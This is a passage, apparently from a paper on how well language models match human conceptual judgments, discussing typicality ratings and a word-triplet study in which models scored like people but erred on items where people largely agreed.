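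Disagreement among people limits how well a model can predict one person's answer. It is a weaker explanation for poor predictions of averages over many people, such as classic typicality ratings, because averages can be stable even when individuals differ. The low typicality scores therefore need another explanation, such as the choice of layer or a real difference in the geometry.

A model can also match the average person's score while making different kinds of errors. In the study of word triplets, people agreed with the majority 82% of the time and disagreed mostly on triplets where the vote was close. The models scored similarly, but some of their errors, such as choosing "rat" over "meow", were on triplets where people had largely agreed.
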